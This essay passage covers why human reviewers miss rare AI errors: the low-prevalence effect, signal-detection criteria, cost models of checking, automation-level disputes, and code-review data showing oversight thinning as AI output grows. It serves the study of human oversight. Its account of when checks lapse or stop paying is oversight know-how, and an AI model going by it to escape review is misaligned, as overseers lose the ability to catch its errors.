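Prevalence is the share of items that contain what a reviewer is looking for. When an AI's error rate drops from 5% to 0.5%, so does the prevalence of errors in its outputs. Psychologists have studied the effects of lower prevalence with visual search tasks, in which people look at a picture and report whether it contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that these tasks differ from older vigilance experiments, in which the signal appeared only briefly. A medical scan or a proposed refund stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on.

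People searching for something miss it more often when it rarely appears, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for targets in pictures resembling those that baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In another comparison in the same paper, people missed 11% of the targets when 44% of the pictures contained one, 25% when 10% did and 52% when 1% did.

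In real work, some targets are far rarer than 1%. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game about screening luggage. Detection rates closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, falling by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in frequency. Players were extremely bad at detecting the rarest items, though they had less at stake than professional screeners.

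Mitroff and Biggs also noted that a category can be much more common than the individual types within it. About 0.5% of mammograms show cancer, but fewer than 0.05% show a particular sign of it, a distortion in the structure of breast tissue. The same is true of an AI's mistakes. If the shop's agent gets one refund in 200 wrong, most of those mistakes may be duplicate payments, while a refund to a fraudster with a forged receipt may come up once in 10,000 requests. An owner who is used to finding duplicates could have very little chance of noticing the forgery.

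The leading explanation of the effect involves two thresholds, which Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. The quitting threshold determines how long someone searches before deciding that nothing is there, and the identification threshold determines how much evidence they need before calling something a target. When targets are rare, people quit earlier and demand more evidence. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that as prevalence falls, searchers look at fewer objects in each picture and say "nothing there" more quickly. They also raise fewer false alarms, as expected if they need more evidence to call something a target.

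Quitting earlier may not fully explain why people miss rare targets. *No stone unturned* studied searches where people had to uncover the material themselves, and again found that they did worse on rare targets. Yet prevalence had no apparent effect on how long they searched, how fast they moved or how much they uncovered. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* gives another possible explanation in its title. That study set the prevalence at 10% or 50% and interrupted participants after a quarter of the searches to ask whether they had been thinking about the task. If mind wandering is the main cause, requiring reviewers to keep each item open longer will not help much.

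Expertise gives only limited protection. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. But the evidence from medicine is mixed. A large 2003 laboratory study of radiologists found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. Most of the other experiments used targets that people recognise on sight, such as a tool or a letter. Errors in contracts or computer programs usually have no fixed appearance, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

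### How misses can rise with no loss of ability

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates how well a reviewer can tell errors from correct outputs from how much evidence the reviewer requires before flagging an error. Suppose the shop's owner reads each proposed refund and forms an impression of how suspicious it is, which can be scored as a number x. Scores for correct refunds follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for wrong refunds follow the same curve shifted up to a mean of 2. The distance between the two means, here 2, is the owner's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". It measures ability and is different from the catch rate d.

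The curves overlap, so no rule separates the two kinds of refund perfectly. The owner refuses every refund that scores above a criterion k. The catch rate is the share of the wrong-refund curve above k, and the wrong-override rate is the share of the correct-refund curve above k. Raising k lowers both rates.

As before, e is the agent's error rate, M the cost of missing an error and W the cost of wrongly refusing a correct refund. A score of x is exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely to come from a wrong refund as from a correct one. Refusing is worthwhile when the expected cost of approval is larger than the expected cost of refusal:

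e × M × exp(d′x − d′²/2) > (1 − e) × W

Solving for x gives the best criterion:

k = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − e)W / (eM)]

If the two mistakes cost the same, M and W cancel out. The criterion with the lowest total cost then depends only on the owner's sensitivity and on how rare errors are. The table shows the results for d′ = 2 and 10,000 refunds.

| Share of refunds that are wrong | Best criterion k | Catch rate | Wrong refunds missed | Correct refunds refused |
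|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 793 | 793 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 539 | 161 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 90 | 5 |

The owner's ability is the same in all three rows. When 1% of refunds are wrong, an owner who misses 90 of the 100 wrong ones looks negligent. With the criterion that was best at 50%, the same owner would catch 84 of them but also refuse about 1,570 correct refunds. That adds up to nearly 1,590 mistakes, compared with 95 under the stricter criterion. Approving everything without looking would lead to 100, so even the best possible review prevents only five mistakes when the error rate is 1%.

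The best criterion is lower if missing an error is worse than refusing a correct refund. If a miss is ten times as bad, the best criterion at 1% prevalence falls to about 2.1, and the owner would catch 44 of the 100 wrong refunds and refuse about 160 correct ones. If a miss is 99 times as bad, that exactly offsets the rarity of errors, so the criterion returns to 1.0 and the catch rate to 84%. The formula depends only on the odds of an error multiplied by how many times worse a miss is, so whenever errors become about ten times rarer, a miss has to be about ten times as bad to justify the same criterion.

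A company that wants reviewers to keep the same standard as errors become rarer has to tell them that a miss is serious enough to justify the resulting mistaken refusals, and then has to accept those refusals. People respond to such incentives, but only partly. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that offering unequal rewards for different targets helped people detect the rare ones quickly and accurately, but that prevalence had the stronger influence when the two conflicted.

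Real reviewers also don't follow the formula exactly. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's participants missed 30% of targets at 1% prevalence, far fewer than the 90% in the table. They may have had a sensitivity above 2, considered misses worse than false alarms, or adjusted their standard less than the formula's optimum. The example also assumes that the owner keeps reading each email properly. If skimming halved d′ to 1, and misses and false alarms were equally bad, the owner would do best at 1% prevalence to approve practically every refund, because hardly any would look suspicious enough to refuse.

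A reviewer's criterion for flagging an error depends on how common they believe errors are, which they learn partly from feedback. Caruso and colleagues review experiments in which people looked for road hazards or abnormal blood cells. In both tasks, people adopted a stricter criterion when targets were rare, but only if the researchers told them whether their answers were right. Other experiments have found the low-prevalence effect without feedback, though feedback seems to strengthen it.

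Rarity can have the opposite effect in some tasks when people get no feedback. People who sort items one at a time into categories with blurred boundaries may widen a category as it becomes rare, including borderline cases they would previously have left out. In the shop, an owner who never learns how past refunds turned out might start refusing requests that are merely unusual. The agent's improvement would then raise the wrong-override rate. Which way a reviewer drifts may depend on whether they learn the outcomes.

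### Remedies in the laboratory

One challenge to the low-prevalence effect is that people may see the rare target but press "no" out of habit after hundreds of "no" answers. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* with 20 young adults who looked for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half could reverse their previous answer by pressing a key during the next picture.

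Without the option to correct their responses, participants missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 19% when 10% did and 31% when 2% did. With it, they missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the effect of prevalence was no longer statistically significant. Nearly all their corrections were to targets they had just missed. In this task, most of the extra misses were therefore slips of action by people who noticed the target just after they had responded.

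This result supports adding a short delay after approval, with a button to cancel the action before it takes effect. An owner who clicks "approve" and immediately realizes it was the wrong customer could still stop the payment. The benefit may be smaller in slower work, because Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per picture on average. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty responses explain the misses of radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. A cancel button also doesn't help an owner who never notices the problem.

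In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues asked participants to pick the item in each picture that most resembled the target, even if the target was absent, instead of reporting whether a target was present. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, they found a strong low-prevalence effect under the usual instructions and none under the new ones.

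Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that the method selects something every time, and almost every selection is harmless when targets are rare. When other researchers added a second step, in which participants decided whether the item they had picked was really a target, the low-prevalence effect came back. Picking the most suspicious refund in each batch of 20 would at least make the shop's owner compare them. The owner would still have to decide whether to refuse the one they picked, knowing that nearly every batch contains no bad refund.

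Several of the more obvious remedies have failed. Becker and colleagues list experiments in which researchers used an eye-tracker to show people which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at, made them wait before answering, or split each picture into two stages. None of these removed the effect. Recording participants on video improved detection overall but did not reduce the gap between common and rare targets. Having two people search produced mixed results.

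Becker and colleagues had more success in their own experiments, published in January 2026, by making targets seem less rare. In the first, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary pictures contained one. About half of the students got 50 extra pictures scattered among the 250 ordinary ones. Each of these contained a T, which the computer circled after the student answered. The other students got 50 extra pictures in a single block halfway through, and 25 of these contained a T. Both methods improved detection in the ordinary pictures, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students also took longer to conclude that a picture contained no T (2.99 seconds compared with 2.76).

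Later experiments in the series found that the benefit was limited. Students looked for two targets, a T and an O, and the extra pictures helped most with whichever letter appeared more often in them. Eye-tracking suggested that the extra pictures drew students' eyes towards things that looked like the familiar target, without making them inspect more items or accept weaker evidence of a target. The final experiment indicated that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone.

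Mistakes planted among an AI's outputs to keep reviewers alert would therefore need to resemble the mistakes the AI really makes, which is hard to arrange for a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. Many planted mistakes might also be needed. In the first experiment, the scattered extra pictures raised the share containing a target from 10% to 25%. Reaching 25% with an AI that errs 0.5% of the time would take nearly 3,300 planted errors for every 10,000 real outputs, adding about a third to the reviewers' work. Fewer might also help, but the experiment didn't test that, and even before the extra pictures were added, its targets were 20 times as common as this AI's errors.

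In an older set of seven experiments, Wolfe and colleagues tried remedies such as pairing searchers and slowing them down. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports that only one of the seven improved the detection of rare targets. It used bursts in which targets were common and searchers received feedback, but it also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets was no more sensitive than the simpler safeguard of having a second person screen the images.

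### Whether more automation makes failures harder to handle

Reliability is how often an automatic system is right. Researchers use "degree of automation" for how much of the job it does. At a low degree, the shop's agent might only highlight suspicious emails. At a higher degree it would recommend a decision, and at a still higher one it would pay the refund itself. An increase in either reliability or degree of automation can leave the owner less involved, but an agent can take over more work without becoming more accurate.

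Some researchers argue that a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. They call this the "lumberjack effect", after the saying about trees that the higher they are, the harder they fall. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey found support for all parts of this claim in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They also found that people using more highly automated systems knew less about the current situation.

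Few of those experiments involved professionals working with realistic systems. In *The absence of degree of automation trade-offs in complex work settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) responded by studying trained operators in a simulated nuclear control room. Crews tested the plant's pressure relief system with the help of a computerised system, which had one manual version and three with increasing degrees of automation. During the test, a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the fault no worse, and by the researchers' measure they were more aware of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

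Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) disputed this conclusion in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their main objection was that a valve in the plant had failed, while the computerised system that helped the operators kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, such as recommending a wrong step or not mentioning a critical condition. Automation that works properly could well help people deal with a broken valve.

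They had several other complaints. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether automation improved performance in normal conditions and worsened it during failures. It measured awareness by asking operators which readings were important at a given moment, but an operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. With only eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, the study may also have been too small to detect a real difference. Operators' own ratings of how far the automation left them out of the loop did follow the lumberjack pattern, although Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.

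The objection about the valve is persuasive when applied to supervising AI. A customer's forged receipt is like the faulty valve, and an agent that reads the emails correctly and reports what it found may help the owner deal with the forgery. The concern about human oversight is mostly that the agent will misread the receipt and recommend payment, which is a failure of the automation. The nuclear study doesn't test that case, but it does show that results from students in simple simulations may not carry over to experienced crews. Wickens and colleagues agreed that the effect's relevance to real workplaces was still an open question.

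More recent work suggests that the type of failure matters as much as the degree of automation. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested two aids together in simulated air traffic control, one that highlighted aircraft that might be in conflict and one that automated more of the work. It concluded that having both could help people notice when the more advanced automation failed, provided the highlighting was still correct. If the highlighting failed too, people did worse, apparently because they relied on it to know where to look.

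The shop's owner would face that second situation if the same agent recommended refunds and highlighted the sentences for the owner to read. If the agent misinterpreted an email, it would probably highlight the wrong sentences too.

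## Why checking stops paying as errors become rare

Some people choose not to check an AI's work. The shop's owner could be alert and able to spot a bad refund, but still decide after months without finding one that reading the emails takes more time than it saves. Economists who study oversight mostly ask when and for whom that decision makes sense.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a company's AI pays invoices from suppliers, and an employee can check each payment before it goes out. Let c be the cost of a check and L the loss if a wrong payment goes through. With e as the error rate and d as the catch rate, a check saves e × d × L on average, so checking pays when

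e × d × L > c

A check that takes an employee two minutes costs $2 at $60 an hour. If the employee catches half of the errors and each error costs $1,000, checking pays only while the error rate is above 0.4%. Each check saves $25 on average at an error rate of 5%, but only 50 cents at 0.1%.

The rule leaves out payments that the employee wrongly blocks, which make checking even less worthwhile. It also treats d and c as fixed, although d may fall and c may rise as the AI improves. People who seldom find an error tend to catch a smaller share of them, and if d drops to 25%, checking costs more than it saves once the error rate is below 0.8%. The remaining errors may also take longer to find. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of how much workers check, assumes that a quick look finds the errors that stand out, while deeper checking means redoing the calculation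 or consulting an expert. Once an AI stops making conspicuous errors, only the deeper, more expensive checks find anything.

If all payments look alike, the rule implies checking either all of them or none. Real payments differ in size, so the company can check only the large ones. At an error rate of 0.1%, with the same $2 check and 50% catch rate, checking is worthwhile for payments above $4,000, assuming that a wrong payment loses the full amount.

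People seem to reason roughly this way. In experiments that *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people weigh the effort of checking against the stakes. AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. One participant would not directly use the AI's output for a high-priority task but accepted it more readily when little was at stake. Another became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

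That last participant was lucky to notice. The rule requires an estimate of the error rate, e, and most people get one by checking. A company that stops checking when the error rate falls to 0.1% may not find out if a software update raises it back to 2%.

### Checking less carefully

An employee can also keep checking but spend less time on each payment. Suppose that each minute of reading costs $1 and halves the chance of missing a $1,000 error. After t minutes, the expected cost of a payment, counting both the reading and any missed error, is

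t + 1,000 × e × 2^(−t)

This cost is lowest when e × 2^(−t), the share of payments still wrong after the check, is about 0.144%. The best amount of reading therefore leaves the same share wrong whatever the AI's error rate.

| AI's error rate | Best reading time | Catch rate | Errors that get through per 10,000 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.1 minutes | 97% | 14 |
| 1% | 2.8 minutes | 86% | 14 |
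| 0.2% | 0.5 minutes | 28% | 14 |
| 0.1% | none | 0% | 10 |

Between the first row and the third, the AI becomes 25 times more accurate, but no fewer errors get through because the company uses the whole improvement to save time. Further improvement in the AI reduces the number of errors that get through only once the error rate falls below 0.144%, where any reading costs more than it saves.

*Counting the Bandages* predicts this pattern for workers who judge the AI's reliability correctly. Under other assumptions about how reading time affects detection, slightly more errors get through when the AI is better. The paper also finds that trusting an AI too much costs more than trusting it too little by the same factor. With the numbers above and a true error rate of 5%, an employee who believes the AI errs half as often as it does lets through twice as many errors, which costs the company an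 extra 44 cents per payment. An employee who believes it errs twice as often as it does wastes 28 cents per payment. These predictions come from a model, and real reviewers may not adjust their reading so precisely.

### Who bears the loss

A check can be worth its cost to society but not to the company that pays for it. Suppose an AI has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $100 million disaster each time it acts, and a reviewer would catch half of these disasters. Each check is then worth $50 to society. If the company would bear only $1 million of the loss, perhaps because it would go bankrupt or the law would not hold it liable for the rest, the same check is worth 50 cents to the company. If a check costs $2, the company loses money on average by making it, even though society gains. Training reviewers to be more attentive doesn't solve this problem, because even a company that understood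 the risk perfectly would choose not to check.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes skipping checks as a rational decision to accept unverified risk. A company skips the check when a failure would cost the company itself less than checking would, and it passes the remaining risk on to everyone else.

The same gap can exist inside the company. An employee who approves a wrong payment usually loses much less than the company does, and if errors are rare, the employee can nearly always get away with not looking. Suppose a careful check takes effort that the employee values at $2 and catches half of the errors. For the check to be worthwhile, the employee would need to have $80 at stake in each error at an error rate of 5%, $800 at 0.5%, and $8,000 at 0.05%. In an analysis that *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites, Bastani and Cachon similarly conclude that the pay needed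 to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

Companies can also check too much. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a whole economy in which owners can pay for verification that discourages AI agents from chasing a measured score at the expense of useful work. When all firms verify more, production expands and wages rise, so each owner earns less from the extra verification than expected. If the firms' AI systems create no common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would make society better off. If they do create a common risk, verification has the further benefit of making losses less likely for everyone. Moving a little money from AI capacity to verification then raises welfare, even in cases where adding verification alone would not. The argument that companies check too little is therefore strongest for errors that harm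 people outside the company.

### How a better AI can lead to worse decisions

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), models a recruiter who must decide whether a job candidate is good enough to interview. The AI gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1. Good candidates tend to score high and bad ones low, and a number a, which is at least 1, measures how informative the score is. If half of all candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with score s is good is

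P = s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can accept the AI's verdict or examine the candidate. Examination always reveals the truth but takes effort C, measured on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. Examining is therefore worth 1 − C, while following the AI is worth the probability that it is right. The recruiter examines only when P lies between C and 1 − C. With C = 0.1, the recruiter examines only if the AI's score implies more than a 10% chance that its verdict is wrong.

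When a = 2, P equals s, so the recruiter rejects anyone who scores below 0.1 and interviews anyone who scores above 0.9 without looking further. A good candidate has a 0.1², or 1%, chance of being rejected this way, and a bad candidate has the same chance of getting an interview. When a = 3, the cutoffs move to 0.25 and 0.75, and each of these chances rises to 0.25³, or 1.56%.

| AI's accuracy by itself | Candidates the recruiter examines | Joint error rate |
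|---|---|---|
| 75% (a = 2) | 80% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% (a = 3) | 41% | 1.56% |
| 96.9% (a = 5) | 10% | 0.66% |

The first improvement in the AI raises the joint error rate by more than half, because the recruiter examines only half as many candidates. The second lowers it, because the AI is now good enough to make up for the recruiter's reduced effort. The recruiter benefits both times, as the average value of a decision, after subtracting the effort spent on it, rises from 0.91 to 0.94 and then to 0.98. Whether the first improvement was bad depends on whether the employer cares about the recruiter's effort or only about mistakes.

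The result assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort is never wrong. Dell'Acqua made this assumption to keep the mathematics simple, and argues that the same tension would exist without it. The tension would be much weaker, though. Suppose a recruiter who makes the effort, and then goes by their own judgement, is right 90% of the time. With the same cost of effort, the joint error rates for the three AIs become 10%, 6.3% and 1.8%, so each improvement in the AI reduces errors. The error rate still rises at first, but only from 10% with no AI to about 10.5% with an AI weaker than any in the table. Here too, a better AI raises the error rate substantially only where the human check was excellent to begin with.

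### The experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua then tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job. They had to select candidates on mathematical ability alone. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each decision had a correct answer. The recruiters earned their normal hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

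Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time ("Bad AI"), about 85% of the time ("Good AI"), or always, and told them roughly how accurate it was. They judged four applications without the AI and eight with it, learning after each whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, which they judged without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

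| Recruiter's AI | Followed its advice | Correct decisions | Accuracy score (out of 10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

Recruiters with the worse AI did slightly better than those with the better one, as Dell'Acqua had predicted. But the difference in correct decisions was only one percentage point and could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.52). The evidence is stronger on the ten-point score, which also rewards confidence in correct answers and penalises confidence in wrong ones (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). Most of the benefit from the worse AI came from more experienced recruiters.

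The clearest difference was that recruiters with the Bad AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than any other group. Those with the Good AI spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, which doesn't quite fit the claim that good AI makes people less attentive. The Bad AI may instead have made recruiters more attentive. The number of times recruiters clicked to reveal information, Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, did not differ significantly between the two AI groups.

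Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the recruiters in the experiment, "if anything", "aren't asleep enough". The Good AI was right 85% of the time by itself, but recruiters who used it were right only 74.4% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation.

Collins correctly calculated 72.3%, 75.4% and 74.4% from the estimates in Dell'Acqua's tables, but in one sentence writes "bad AI" where the argument requires the good one. For every 100 applications, recruiters with the Good AI changed about 11 more of its answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For recruiters with the Bad AI, the two kinds of change were roughly equal. Recruiters whose AI was always right still rejected about 15% of its advice, even though Dell'Acqua had told them it was right more than 99% of the time. The figures also contradict a popular account of the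 experiment that Collins quotes from Ethan Mollick's *Co-Intelligence*, in which recruiters with high-quality AI decided worse than those with none. Recruiters with high-quality AI did about two percentage points better, though that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

In Dell'Acqua's model, distrusting the AI never hurts, because a recruiter who distrusts it examines the candidate and always gets the right answer. Real recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Other people also override advice that is better than their own judgement. In an experiment on how concern for one's image affects AI use, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) found that some participants replaced recommendations they knew were 85% accurate with their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time.

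Collins also doubts that the original finding would replicate. Dell'Acqua described the Good AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the Bad AI as performing "well" with "some mistakes". Recruiters may have reacted to these words more than to the difference between 75% and 85%. If so, a company could keep the better AI and describe it more modestly.

Collins proposes taking people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. The case for doing so is good when all mistakes do about the same harm and the AI makes fewer of them than people do, but it is weaker when the AI is nearly always right and occasionally makes a disastrous mistake.

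### When a company might want a less reliable AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) examines whether a company should ever choose a worse AI to preserve its employees' effort. In the paper's model, a company must pick one of several projects without knowing what they are worth. An AI identifies the company's best project with probability E. An employee can also search, and is more likely to succeed by working harder, but the employee's favourite project is worth only a fraction α of the company's best. If the AI has the final say, the company uses the employee's choice only when the AI finds nothing. A better AI makes the employee's work less likely to matter, so the employee works less.

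In the simplest version, the employee succeeds with probability 1 − E. If the best project is worth 100 and α is 0.8, the company's expected return is

100E + 80(1 − E)²

With no AI, the employee always succeeds and the company gets 80. With an AI that succeeds 37.5% of the time, the company gets only 69, because the employee cuts back by more than the AI contributes. The company does better than with no AI only if the AI succeeds more than 75% of the time. At 90%, the company gets 91.

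This example again starts with an employee who never fails when working alone. If the employee had half as much to gain from finding a project, and therefore succeeded half as often, the return would be 100E + 40(1 − E)², which rises whenever the AI improves. Athey and colleagues show more generally that a company may prefer a worse AI if its employees want much the same things as it does and their effort falls steeply as the AI improves.

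The company can also keep the employee's effort up by giving them the final say, because they can then choose a project they found themselves even when the AI has found one too. Athey and colleagues also describe "antagonistic AI", which a company deliberately biases towards projects the employee dislikes so that the employee works harder to avoid them.

The basic model fits an employee who fills in for an AI better than one who checks it. In the model, the AI either finds the best project or finds nothing, and everyone knows which, so it never confidently makes a bad recommendation, such as paying a fraudster. Making an AI less reliable also immediately causes more ordinary errors, which can outweigh the benefit of a more attentive reviewer. In the earlier example of an AI that became ten times more accurate, going back to the old version would more than double the share of outputs still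 wrong after review.

### When output outgrows the reviewers

A company can increase an AI's output within hours by running it on more computers, but it can't add competent reviewers that quickly. Suppose an employee has 400 minutes a day to check payments, and each minute spent on a payment halves the chance of missing an error in it. The AI makes 80 payments a day and gets 5% of them wrong. With five minutes for each payment, the employee misses one error in 32. The AI then becomes ten times more accurate, and the company gives it ten times as many payments. There are still four errors a day, but the employee now has half a minute per payment and misses 71% of them. Uncaught errors rise from one every eight days to nearly three a day. Even the share of payments that are wrong after review more than doubles, from 0.16% to 0.35%.

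Checking is still worth the money in this case. If a minute of reading still costs $1 and an error $1,000, the best reading time at the new error rate is about 1.8 minutes, so the company would save money by employing three or four reviewers. Whether total risk rises therefore depends partly on whether companies hire enough reviewers as they expand their use of AI.

In Catalini and colleagues' model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and stored knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result rises with the reviewer's wage and the time a mistake takes to show up, and falls with the reviewer's experience. A programming error may appear in milliseconds, and a bad investment only after years. More experienced reviewers work faster but charge more. One who is twice as fast and three times as expensive raises the cost of a check by half.

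Catalini and colleagues use the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. They expect this zone to grow, because each company gains from using AI there and bears only part of the risk. Competition adds to the pressure, since a company that skips a $2 check can undercut a careful rival until the rare disaster happens. Workers feel similar pressure. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* worried about falling behind others without AI tools. Catalini and colleagues also expect companies to have AI check other AI, which costs very little, but warn that both may miss the same errors.

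Their paper is theoretical and assumes that checking remains limited by scarce human time. They accept that better monitoring tools and faster training could ease that limit. Outputs that are easier to check could also ease it. *Counting the Bandages* predicts that supplying sources, tests or a clear list of changes would reduce both the time people spend and the errors they miss, whereas greater accuracy would mainly save time.

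### What happened to code review

Software companies offer the best evidence so far, because they keep records of who reviewed what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

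| | Before or early in the rollout | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | – | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers acting as reviewers | – | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People did more reviewing than before, even though the percentages fell. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number that received a written human comment rose by roughly two-thirds. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. About nine times as many pull requests received no human review. This looks more like a shortage of reviewers' time than a decision that AI code no longer needed checking, though the study didn't measure what reviewers believed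 about the AI's error rate.

If human review had been stopping many serious errors, and neither better AI code nor automated review had replaced it, developers should have had to undo more changes later. He and colleagues found instead that the share of pull requests reversing an earlier change fell slightly across the company, and that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is also what one would expect under the cost rule if the lost reviews had been catching little.

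He et al. are cautious about the reversal rate, for good reason. Developers reverse a change when they notice a problem soon enough and reversal is the easiest fix. The figures therefore don't count security holes that nobody has found, or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The number of reversals can also grow while the percentage stays steady. Each developer made about 1.4 times as many reversals and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The data also come from one company with generous AI budgets and many new projects, and other companies may not resemble it.

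Open-source software shows a similar shortage of attention. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that contributors closed most AI-assisted pull requests without any explicit review. But when reviewers do look at AI code, they don't approve it automatically. A study of 278,790 review conversations, summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than code written by people. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from a first human review to acceptance.

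Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Reviewers still looked at about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as before, but their comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of the early-2024 level. For pull requests with traces of AI, the rate fell to 36% of its early-2024 level. A manager who tracked only the share of changes with a review would have seen almost no decline for pull requests without signs of AI use.

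Reviewers may have left fewer comments per line without understanding less, since some code needs no comment and contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code. Staff at AI companies describe a loss of understanding more directly. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick pieces of AI research and question the people responsible, without AI assistance, about how the work was done and why. If nobody could explain the work, the company would have to pause it and any release that depends on it.

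## Whether reviewers can tell a wrong answer from a right one

A reviewer with the time and a strong incentive to check an answer can still approve a wrong one because it looks right. Critics of human oversight expect this to happen more often as AI improves. They give several reasons, some with much better evidence than others.

The AI may know more than the reviewer, as it plainly does on the science test GPQA, where the leading model now outscores human experts. But people can often check an answer they could never have found. A computer may need weeks to find the factors of a huge number, while anyone can multiply them to confirm the result. The reviewer's lack of knowledge matters most when the only way to check a judgement is to make it again, as when interpreting a scan or a heart sound. Most experiments on human review use tasks like these.

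Easy errors may also disappear first, leaving the reviewer with the hard ones. This is mostly inference, because it assumes that developers find and fix conspicuous errors soonest. There is better evidence that some errors are much easier to catch than others. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists reviewed marks that an AI or another radiologist had made on mammograms. They corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits and 46% of those about tiny ones, but only 21% of those about harmless masses. Across all three types, they corrected 119 of 265 false alarms, or 45%. If developers stopped the AI from flagging harmless calcium, the reviewers' success rate would fall from 45% to 21% even if they worked just as carefully. The experiment used one version of one AI,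 so it can't show which false alarms developers would eliminate first.

The claim that fluent writing hides the remaining errors has the least evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes it as plausible that confident language makes people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation, but found no study that tested this directly.

### A heart-sound AI that stopped working

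*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI getting worse. The paper calls all 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but edited its answers so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had broken.

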